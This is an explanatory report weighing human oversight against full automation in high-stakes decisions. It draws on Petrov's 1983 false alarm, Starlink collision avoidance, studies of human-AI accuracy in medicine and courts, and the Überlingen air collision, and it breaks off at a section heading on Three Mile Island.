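# Human involvement versus full automation in high-stakes decisions

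## What is given up when a person is kept in a decision?

Automating a decision means giving a machine some or all of the work of making it. Under full automation, a machine selects an action and carries it out, and no person can change the decision in time. Many organisations instead keep a person who must approve the action or can still stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces this practice to aviation, where the person was there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where someone had to authorise the consequential act, and to machine learning, where people's corrections are used for further training. Machines now make many decisions faster and more accurately than people do, so keeping a person involved often means giving up some speed or accuracy.

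How much is given up varies greatly from case to case. Satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, steer around debris and other spacecraft without anyone approving the move. A satellite fires its thruster when the estimated chance of a collision rises above 3 in 10 million. In a filing to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 such moves between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds.

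Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow, had a single warning to judge on 26 September 1983. The computers reported five incoming American missiles and rated the reliability of the alert "highest". Petrov rang headquarters and reported a malfunction. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) recounts that he learned he was right 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

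A third kind of decision has not yet come up in practice. Some scientists study whether spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. According to *Who decides?* (2026), an article from the British state research funder ARIA, governments have not agreed on who would decide to do this or who would control it, although use in one region could change the weather across the globe. People would certainly be involved in this decision, and the difficulty is agreeing on which people, much more than acting quickly.

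### Four stages of a decision

"The decision" is too broad a term to describe what a machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree.

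At Petrov's base, the first two stages were highly automated. Satellites gathered the data and computers analysed it, running each target through 28 or 29 checks by his account. In the third stage, Petrov had to choose whether to pass the warning on, and the Soviet leadership would then order any retaliation. Radar operators told him they could see no missiles, but the protocol required him to go by the computer readouts. If he had followed it, the computers would in effect have made the third-stage decision.

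When a Starlink satellite moves to avoid a collision, all four stages run largely without people, but the first still depends on data that people supply, sometimes carelessly. The computers need other spacecraft's predicted paths, and SpaceX complains that many operators do not share them or share ones that are physically impossible.

Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation changes what the remaining person does and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. They therefore made the effect on human performance their first test of a design, and the reliability of the automation and the severity of its consequences their second. A person who handles only the third stage, working from an analysis they did not do, has a different job from someone who handled all four.

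### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, acts and senses again. The quickest way to tell these roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When a human is *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the standing instructions that programmers write for AI software agents, found a human approval step in 36 percent of them. The steps clustered around destructive actions, live systems, money and dealings with outsiders. In a typical case, an agent must get approval before it deletes a customer database.

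With a human *on the loop*, the machine works by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when an engineer follows a group of software agents on a dashboard and steps in at an alert. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines this arrangement causally, as one in which the main chain of events runs to its end by default and the person stands outside it, able to veto, modify or confirm.

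A human *over the loop* sets the goals, limits and rules beforehand and reviews the results, but does not handle individual decisions. SpaceX's staff are over the loop when they choose 3 in 10 million as the threshold for a dodge, even though each dodge is fully automatic. The nearest official term is "human-in-command", which the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI list alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop".

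Some machines work too quickly for anyone to supervise, so they have to be automated. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel-injector pumps, which engineers control through limits built in ahead of time. The paper points out that before such a system runs, someone must have described it and every situation in which the limits must hold. This is routine for a pump but much harder for a system that meets situations its designers never listed.

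Papers use these labels differently. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses "on the loop" for a group of tutors who read students' conversations with an AI system afterwards and correct its answers. The student has already had the answer by then, so in the terms above the tutors are over the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) goes further and argues that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop tells the reader little about who controls what. The argument has some merit, since Manheim and Homewood describe posts in which someone merely approves a result that the computer has already fixed, which gives an automated process a veneer of human judgement. The labels are still useful for stating how an arrangement is meant to work, provided nobody takes them as evidence that it works that way.

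The industry engineers and managers interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human".

### What a person can cost

Performance means how well an arrangement does on a stated measure, and the four that matter most here are accuracy, speed, volume and money. Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right, speed is the time from signal to action, and volume is the number of cases handled. Money covers wages, equipment and the cost of delay. Keeping a person in the decision may worsen performance on one measure without affecting another. An override (a person's decision to reject or reverse what the machine recommends or does) improves accuracy when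 the machine was wrong and reduces it when the machine was right.

The measures can also be converted into one another, as a rough calculation for Starlink shows. Suppose SpaceX had required a person to approve every dodge in that half-year, and each approval took five minutes. At one dodge every 76 seconds, about four people would need to be on duty at any moment, which means employing about seventeen full-time staff. SpaceX could afford that, so the loss in volume becomes a modest loss of money, as long as the warnings arrive early enough for a five-minute delay not to matter. The benefit is less clear, because the approvers would be looking at the same orbital data as the computer, and nobody has an intuition for a collision risk of 3 in 10 million.

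The cost would also rise above seventeen salaries. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reports that the network made more than 355,000 dodges in the year to May 2026, over three times the number for 2024, while the fleet grew only from about 6,000 satellites to just over 10,000. A stricter threshold for dodging may explain part of the rise. But Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in one layer of orbit roughly quadruples the number of pairs to watch.

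People give up more by requiring a human check on office and research work as AI improves, and it has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a general-purpose AI model, reported scores of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, at about 40 minutes a task, and 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Writers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried the model on their daily work and judged it one of the first models to be a fully capable engineer.

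Someone who rechecks every step of such work loses much of the time the model saved. But the model's OSWorld score is below 75%, so it still makes errors that a check could catch.

### Two ways of being wrong

Accuracy combines two kinds of error whose consequences can differ enormously. A *wrongful action* is acting when one should not have, as when a commander acts on a false alarm, and a *miss* is failing to act when one should have. Petrov would have committed a wrongful action if he had passed the warning on, and his report of a malfunction would have been a miss if the missiles had been real. Thirty years later he put the odds that they were real at 50-50.

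A satellite can err by dodging needlessly or by failing to avoid a collision. SpaceX accepts an almost unlimited number of needless dodges to avoid collisions. When a satellite moves at a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, the move is unnecessary in all but three of every ten million cases. Sgobba complains that satellites spend their time "dodging ghosts", which burns fuel and shortens their working lives. The usual industry threshold, which SpaceX gives as 1 in 10,000, saves fuel but accepts more danger. The right threshold depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each error would be. A person over the loop chooses the threshold once, for hundreds of thousands of later decisions.

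It also matters whether anyone can repair the error. A decision is *irreversible* when nobody can undo its main effects without unacceptable loss. The satellite can return to its old orbit after a needless dodge by using a little more fuel. Petrov, by contrast, knew that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* argues that users trust plausible plans too readily, so a person should check a software agent's irreversible steps but need not check routine ones.

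Waiting still carries risk, because failing to act can be as irreversible as acting wrongly. A satellite that waits for a person to approve a maneuver may be destroyed before the approval arrives.

### When one decision reaches most of the world

A *planetary-scale system* is one in which a single decision or failure can affect much of the world's population at once. Nuclear arsenals and deliberate changes to the climate are the clearest examples. Global computing networks and orbital traffic as a whole also qualify, but a single Starlink satellite's maneuver to avoid a collision does not.

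Most evidence about people and machines comes from small, frequent decisions, which an average describes well. A bank that wrongly blocks one card payment in a thousand can apologise, refund the fee and carry on. An average is a poor guide to a missile-warning system with the same error rate, because a single error might start a war that nobody survives.

Failure rates are also hard to know. A system that has worked a hundred times without failing could still have a true failure rate of 3 percent, because a system with that rate would pass a hundred independent trials about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Nuclear crises and climate interventions do not provide even a hundred comparable trials.

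Risks too small to notice in one case can grow large over many. Hugh Lewis, professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a dodge brings the chance of a collision down to about one in a million, which is negligible until one makes a million dodges. Lewis expects Starlink to pass that total as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over $n$ dodges with remaining risk $p$ each is

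$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and for $p = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10^{6}$ this comes to about 63 percent. Lewis's figure is probably too high for these satellites, which already move at 3 in 10 million. Put that lower number in and the answer is still 26 percent. Independence is a generous assumption as well. Satellites that share software and data can share a fault, and then the errors arrive together.

These drawbacks don't settle whether a person should be kept in the decision. The Petrov incident is the best-known argument that people are worth keeping despite them. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues more generally that people should keep the final say because AI systems do well within the range of their training but may do poorly in situations unlike it. A false alarm that passes every computer check seems to be such a situation.

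Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. His colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have raised the alarm. If he was right, a person in the loop would have passed the false warning upward on most other nights of the year. People also make errors that no machine would have made, and some are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Manheim and Homewood warn that the known problems of putting a human in the loop can make a system less useful or even harmful, depending on its design and setting. Researchers can measure how often people improve a decision and how often they worsen one, at least where decisions are small and frequent enough to score.

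## How much accuracy is lost when a person has the last word?

Researchers can measure this loss by giving the same cases to people alone, to a machine alone, and to people who see the machine's answer and can change it. If people with the machine score lower than the machine alone, giving them the last word has reduced accuracy. Many experimenters never test the machine alone, so they can show that AI helps people but can't tell whether accuracy rises or falls when people can change the AI's answers.

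In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

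Hedges' g is a difference between two averages, expressed in units of how widely individual scores spread:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}}-\bar{x}_{\text{better alone}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, and $J$ is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. Dividing by $s$ puts different measures of performance on one scale, such as the share of images people classify correctly and the size of their errors in predicting house prices. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 places the average human-AI team at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. A g of −0.23 does not convert into a fixed number of percentage points, because $s$ varies between experiments.

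The baseline is strict because Vaccaro and colleagues picked the better performer, the people or the AI, after seeing each experiment's results, whereas a hospital has to choose before it knows which is better. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average describes few of them well, so the results for subgroups of experiments are more useful.

### Who was better to begin with

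When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better alone, adding people reduced performance (g = −0.54). Organisations considering full automation are usually in the second situation, since few would automate a decision that their staff make better than the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds from photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task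 are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who scores 55 percent on hotel reviews, barely better than chance, has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. On decisions, meaning choices among fixed options, the combination did worse than the better party by 0.27. It did better by 0.19 on creating open-ended content, but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as decision tasks, and summarising social media posts and generating images as creative ones. The 0.27 shortfall is the relevant result for approving a satellite's avoidance manoeuvre or relaying a missile warning, since both are choices among fixed options.

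The experiments may have been unfair to people. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. With it, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and without it they did worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

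The idea is plausible, since it is hard to evaluate an explanation without learning whether it led to the right answer. But none of the experimenters deliberately varied the feedback, so studies with and without it may differ in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative. Feedback also depends on the true answer arriving soon and often. A bail judge may wait months for it, and an officer at a missile-warning station may never see a real attack.

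Another obvious weakness of the 2024 meta-analysis is that its experiments are old. They stop in mid-2023 and mostly involve AI that classifies or predicts. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis restricted to generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the data, and checked samples of the work themselves. Of 1,955 results, only 171, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. In those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

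The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is close to an independent replication. The second included only peer-reviewed work, so the models it covers lag well behind current ones.

### Rescued answers and spoiled ones

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short personal stories, such as an account of a car accident, were truthful or deceptive. Half of the stories were truthful. Participants saw an AI verdict on a sliding scale beside each story, then gave their own. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts to be right 89 percent of the time for one group and 54 percent for the other.

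The researchers scored both people and AI by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true story. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The good AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. The poor AI scored 0.54 alone, and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

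People moved furthest from the AI's verdict when it was most confident that someone was lying. The scale explains some of this, because a verdict at the far end can only move back towards the middle. But their deviations did not grow in the same way when the AI was confident that a story was true, so people do seem to have been reluctant to accuse. Untrained people detect lies at roughly chance level, and in this experiment departing from a good detector mostly meant moving towards a guess. Real lie detectors are less reliable than this invented one and often fail on kinds of story they were not trained on.

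Doctors are a harder test because they know far more about medicine than these participants knew about lying. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises three randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 scored strongly by itself. In a 2025 trial about managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors used the AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved on conventional resources, but the doctors with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone. These trials suggest that the doctors' time added little accuracy, though they do not establish that the doctors made the AI's answers worse.

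In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians answered, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so giving the physicians the last word lowered accuracy by about five points compared with using the model alone.

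| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 cases, 467 right at the end | 48 cases, 31 right at the end |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 cases, 110 right at the end | 44 cases, none right at the end |

The physicians' final answers were right in 31 cases where the model was wrong, and wrong in 67 cases where the model was right. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and was still wrong after reading the model's correct one.

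The same bookkeeping works for any arrangement in which a person reviews a machine's answers. Suppose the machine is right in a share $a$ of cases, the person corrects a share $r$ of its errors, and the person replaces a share $s$ of its right answers with wrong ones. The change in accuracy is then

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s.$$

The physicians corrected 34 percent of the model's errors ($r$) and spoiled 10 percent of its right answers ($s$). They still lost accuracy, because the model gave seven right answers for every wrong one. To break even, they could have spoiled no more than about 5 percent of the right answers. If the model had been right 99 percent of the time and they had corrected the same share of its errors, the limit would have been about one right answer in 300.

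The model's 87.5 percent probably overstates its ability, because the questions came from public exam-style collections that may have been in its training data. A system using the same family of model got 62 percent right on open-ended questions about newly published cases, though the open-ended format also made those questions harder. But Chanda and colleagues used a fairly modest model in the physician experiment. GPT-5, a stronger model, scored about 93 percent on a larger set of the multiple-choice questions.

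*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), by contrast, found that people working with GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, were more accurate than either the people or the model alone. The study used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 percent right, and GPT-4o alone got 71 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and working with a small model that scored only 39 percent by itself raised it by 16 points.

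Being able to talk to the model seems to have made the difference, because people could question an answer, supply a missing step or ask again. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and no chance to reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. Someone who can only approve or veto a machine's proposal is much closer to the people in that older experiment. Models have also improved a great deal at mathematics since GPT-4o, so a partner has fewer errors to catch.

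### Judges who override a risk score

Courts provide evidence from decisions that matter to the people making them, unlike most decisions in experiments. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a computed risk score and a recommendation, and is free to ignore both. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

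Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers estimated these missing outcomes by relying on the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have held, and what those people do after release helps to estimate what the strict judge's detainees would have done. The researchers then compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. If the shares differed, a judge who simply preferred to detain more people would look like a better predictor.

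Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent of its usual level. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Their politics and years of experience were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made good use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight than the others to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about overrides suits every judge. But their sample had only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people, and finding them took years of court records and elaborate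 statistics. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would need a way to recognise them sooner.

The wider evidence on courts is less favourable to the algorithms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. In some of the cases, judges saw the score from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known tool that adds up nine factors. They followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time when they had it, and their error rates were about the same with or without it. Full automation would have been less accurate in this trial. An analysis found that the tool's recommendations alone misclassified more defendants than the unaided judges did and were needlessly harsh in demanding cash bail.

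These findings are less contradictory than they look, because how much accuracy a court loses by letting judges decide depends heavily on which algorithm they can overrule. Most risk scores in use are simple formulas. Studies of the common pretrial tools put their area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73, which is closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect prediction (1). But in a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, following a more sophisticated model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent, compared with the judges' own decisions.

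### Radiologists and blood clots in the lung

Some of the best evidence for keeping a person involved comes from hospitals that use AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on chest scans. The medical equipment news outlet DOTmed reports on a study of more than 32,000 scans. Specialist radiologists reviewed every case where the AI and the original radiologist had disagreed, and found that the original radiologist was right in 88.7 percent of them. The reviewers sided with the radiologist in 85.6 percent of the cases where only the AI had flagged a clot, and in 89.8 percent of the cases where only the radiologist had.

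The reviewers were radiologists themselves, which may have helped the radiologists' side a little but could hardly account for such a lopsided result. Of the confirmed clots, 15 percent were missed by the AI but found by radiologists. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, a professor of radiology at the Zucker School of Medicine, said that radiologists who had the AI's output caught 99.2 percent of clots, so removing the radiologist would have been a serious mistake.

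Two smaller studies show that the effect of human involvement depends heavily on the particular system. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, which covered three hospitals, the AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and the two together made 7. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, while radiologists more often missed a clot, so each could catch the other's mistakes.

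In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, however, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Across 3,316 patients, it missed 23 clots and raised 2 false alarms, while the radiologists' reports missed 60 clots and raised 9 false alarms. A radiologist who overruled the AI at random would usually have been wrong, but rechecking the scans where it disagreed with the report would have caught dozens of missed clots.

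Radiologists also change how they use a system as they get to know it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans, before and after a hospital network introduced a tool that flags clots. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged in its first year, but only 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that its warnings were usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully; the data do not show which. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same throughout.

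Radiologists again varied widely around the average, with some rejecting half of the AI's warnings and others accepting nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, they cannot all have been using the tool well. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, both agreed in 54 percent of the repeat scans that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong in those cases, but doctors treat such clots with blood thinners, so some may have dissolved before the second scan.

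### How the human share shrank in chess

After IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people and computers playing chess together were for some time stronger than either alone. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both he and his opponent could consult a computer during the game. A 2005 online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were skilled at noticing where their programs disagreed and deciding which lines to examine further.

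Chess programs then kept improving. A person who overrules a leading program's move today is far more likely to spoil a good move than to rescue a bad one, as the formula above predicts when $a$ gets close to 1. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers freely, people still choose the programs, decide which positions to give more computing time and prepare openings. Top correspondence players now draw nearly all their games, so their contributions rarely change a result.

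Nobody measured the decline carefully enough to say what year human moves stopped helping. Chess also suits machines unusually well, because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself millions of times, neither of which is true in a bail court or a missile-warning centre.

### What the experiments leave out

To tell whether an override was right, a researcher needs to know the correct answer. The stories in the lie-detection experiment were labelled true or false, the medical questions had an answer key, and specialists could re-examine the lung scans. Even in the courts, where nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers could estimate this from the decisions of more lenient judges. A government deciding whether to cool the planet would have no answer key and no second planet for comparison, so it might never learn how the alternative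 would have turned out.

Most of these decisions are also frequent and can do only limited harm, so average accuracy is a poor guide to rare disasters. If a person prevented one catastrophe in 100,000 decisions but wrongly changed 50 harmless ones, the measured effect of keeping that person would be a small loss of accuracy.

The cases are also mostly ordinary. Experimenters tend to draw them from the same sort of material used to train the AI, so few of these studies test Xu's argument for keeping people, which concerns situations unlike the training data. The judges who beat the algorithm are some evidence for Xu's argument, since they apparently succeeded by noticing things outside the algorithm's data. But their less successful colleagues could see the same things and made worse decisions.

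The results are therefore a good guide for a hospital or a court that handles thousands of similar cases and can check how they turned out. They are much less useful for judging Stanislav Petrov's decision to report a malfunction. Researchers would need many false alarms and many real attacks to find out whether officers like him overrule warning computers well or badly, but they have a handful of false alarms and no attacks.

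## What errors do people bring into decisions that machines would avoid?

Experiments show how often people change a machine's right answer to a wrong one, but seldom how it happens. Accident investigators and auditors can show more of this because they reconstruct what each person saw, believed and did. Their records also help us judge whether a machine in the same position would have avoided each error. In several famous accidents, it would not have, or would have only if it had been designed differently.

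### Different answers to the same case

People who judge the same case often disagree, and one person may disagree with their own earlier judgement. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation *noise*. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of their book *Noise*, describes an audit that two of them conducted at an insurance company. When underwriters priced identical policies, the median difference between their prices was 55 percent. Claims adjusters differed by 43 percent on identical claims. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10 percent.

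A difference of 55 percent means that one underwriter might quote \$10,000 and a colleague \$17,600 for the same customer. Suppose the right price is exactly halfway, at \$13,800. The two are then correct on average, but the company loses the customer if the high quote goes out and loses money if the low one does. For any single case, the squared error averaged over the people who might judge it is

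$$b^2 + v,$$

where $b$ is their average error and $v$ is the variance of their answers. Here $b$ is zero and the whole error is noise. A fixed formula always gives the same answer, so its $v$ is zero, and a formula that was wrong by \$3,000 on this policy would still beat the underwriters, who are each wrong by \$3,800. This is much of the reason why crude statistical formulas so often predict better than experts.

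Some of the noise in human decisions comes from people being harsher or more lenient overall than their colleagues. In the United States, convicted bank robbers get anything from five to eighteen years depending on the judge. People also differ in how they react to particular cases, and each person's judgement changes from day to day. Fingerprint examiners have changed their opinions when shown the same prints again weeks later.

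Binding rules reduce this variation even when people still apply them. A 1984 law gave American judges mandatory sentencing ranges, and sentences became noticeably more uniform. In 2005 the Supreme Court turned the ranges into recommendations, and the disparity doubled.

Language models are less consistent than a formula. A model generates its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness at each step, and a setting called temperature controls the amount. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 questions based on real court cases. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all the randomness, the models sometimes picked different winners when given the same question again.

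*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found that two runs of one model on the same 50 court judgments agreed less on which legal issues the judgments contained (78.3 percent on a standard overlap score) than two human experts did (88.1 percent). In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models repeatedly judged which of two answers was better, with the randomness left on, and changed their verdicts about 14 percent of the time. The changes were concentrated in a minority of the questions, and on more than a quarter of the questions, each model gave the same verdict every time.

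Machines have done better in other legal tests. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which law professor Eric Posner described one such test. Human judges deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a case reached inconsistent results and made occasional mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and made none.

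Posner suspects that such consistency may also be a weakness. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already considered. The judges leaned slightly towards a defendant whom the case file portrayed sympathetically, while GPT-4o followed precedent. Whether the judges' leaning is an error depends on whether sympathy should count. An insurance policy's price can turn out to be too high or too low, but it's less obvious that a criminal sentence has one right length.

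A company can make a language model more consistent by running it many times and taking the majority answer, which is far cheaper than convening a hundred underwriters. But decisions will still vary if different offices use different models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which five advanced AI systems had to advise whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Using the same model everywhere removes this disagreement, but the model will then repeat any mistake in every similar case.

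### Überlingen and the controller's instruction

Airliners carry a system called TCAS in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until they are closest. At cruising altitude, it alerts the crews when about 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues instructions, and the computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Its designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds, without asking a controller first.

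On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, seven seconds after the controller began speaking, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system said "climb", but a senior pilot answered, "He is guiding us down." The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

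German investigators concluded in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the two aircraft that collided would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The collision is therefore an unusually clear case of people overriding a correct machine, and an autopilot connected to TCAS would have prevented it.

The Tupolev's pilots had reasons to follow the controller over TCAS. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator had taught its crews to put TCAS first. Both crews followed their training, and the contradiction between their rules made the accident possible.

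Three months later the investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation rules, to give TCAS instructions priority over those from controllers. In March 2003 ICAO adopted stronger rules on following TCAS and never manoeuvring against it, and these took effect that November.

Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS instructions. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, examined a year of radar recordings containing 1,176 instructions that lasted more than eight seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, reports that pilots had reached the required rate of climb or descent at eight seconds in 38 percent of cases by a strict scoring method and 55 percent by a more lenient one. Pilots flew the opposite way, the most dangerous response, in 34 percent of cases by the strict method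 and 1 percent by the lenient one. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, because the lenient method allows for aircraft that are still climbing eight seconds after the instruction even though their pilots have started to turn the climb into a descent. By twelve seconds, the strict method's figure for flying the opposite way had halved.

Even on the lenient count, pilots flew nearly half of the instructions incorrectly or too weakly. These errors were not necessarily dangerous, and FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL admitted the study was poorly suited to determining whether safety had suffered. Most of the instructions were to level off, which TCAS often issues because it cannot detect that an aircraft is about to level off anyway.

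Manufacturers have responded by automating the manoeuvre. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR Joint Undertaking, proposed linking TCAS to the autopilot because pilots often do not respond as intended. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the company's version, in which the autopilot can fly the whole manoeuvre while the crew watches. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by two of its aircraft types and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of the cases where TCAS issued an instruction. Airbus has an interest in promoting its own product, but the figure suggests that pilots will hand over this decision when they can.

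### Cooling water at Three Mile Island

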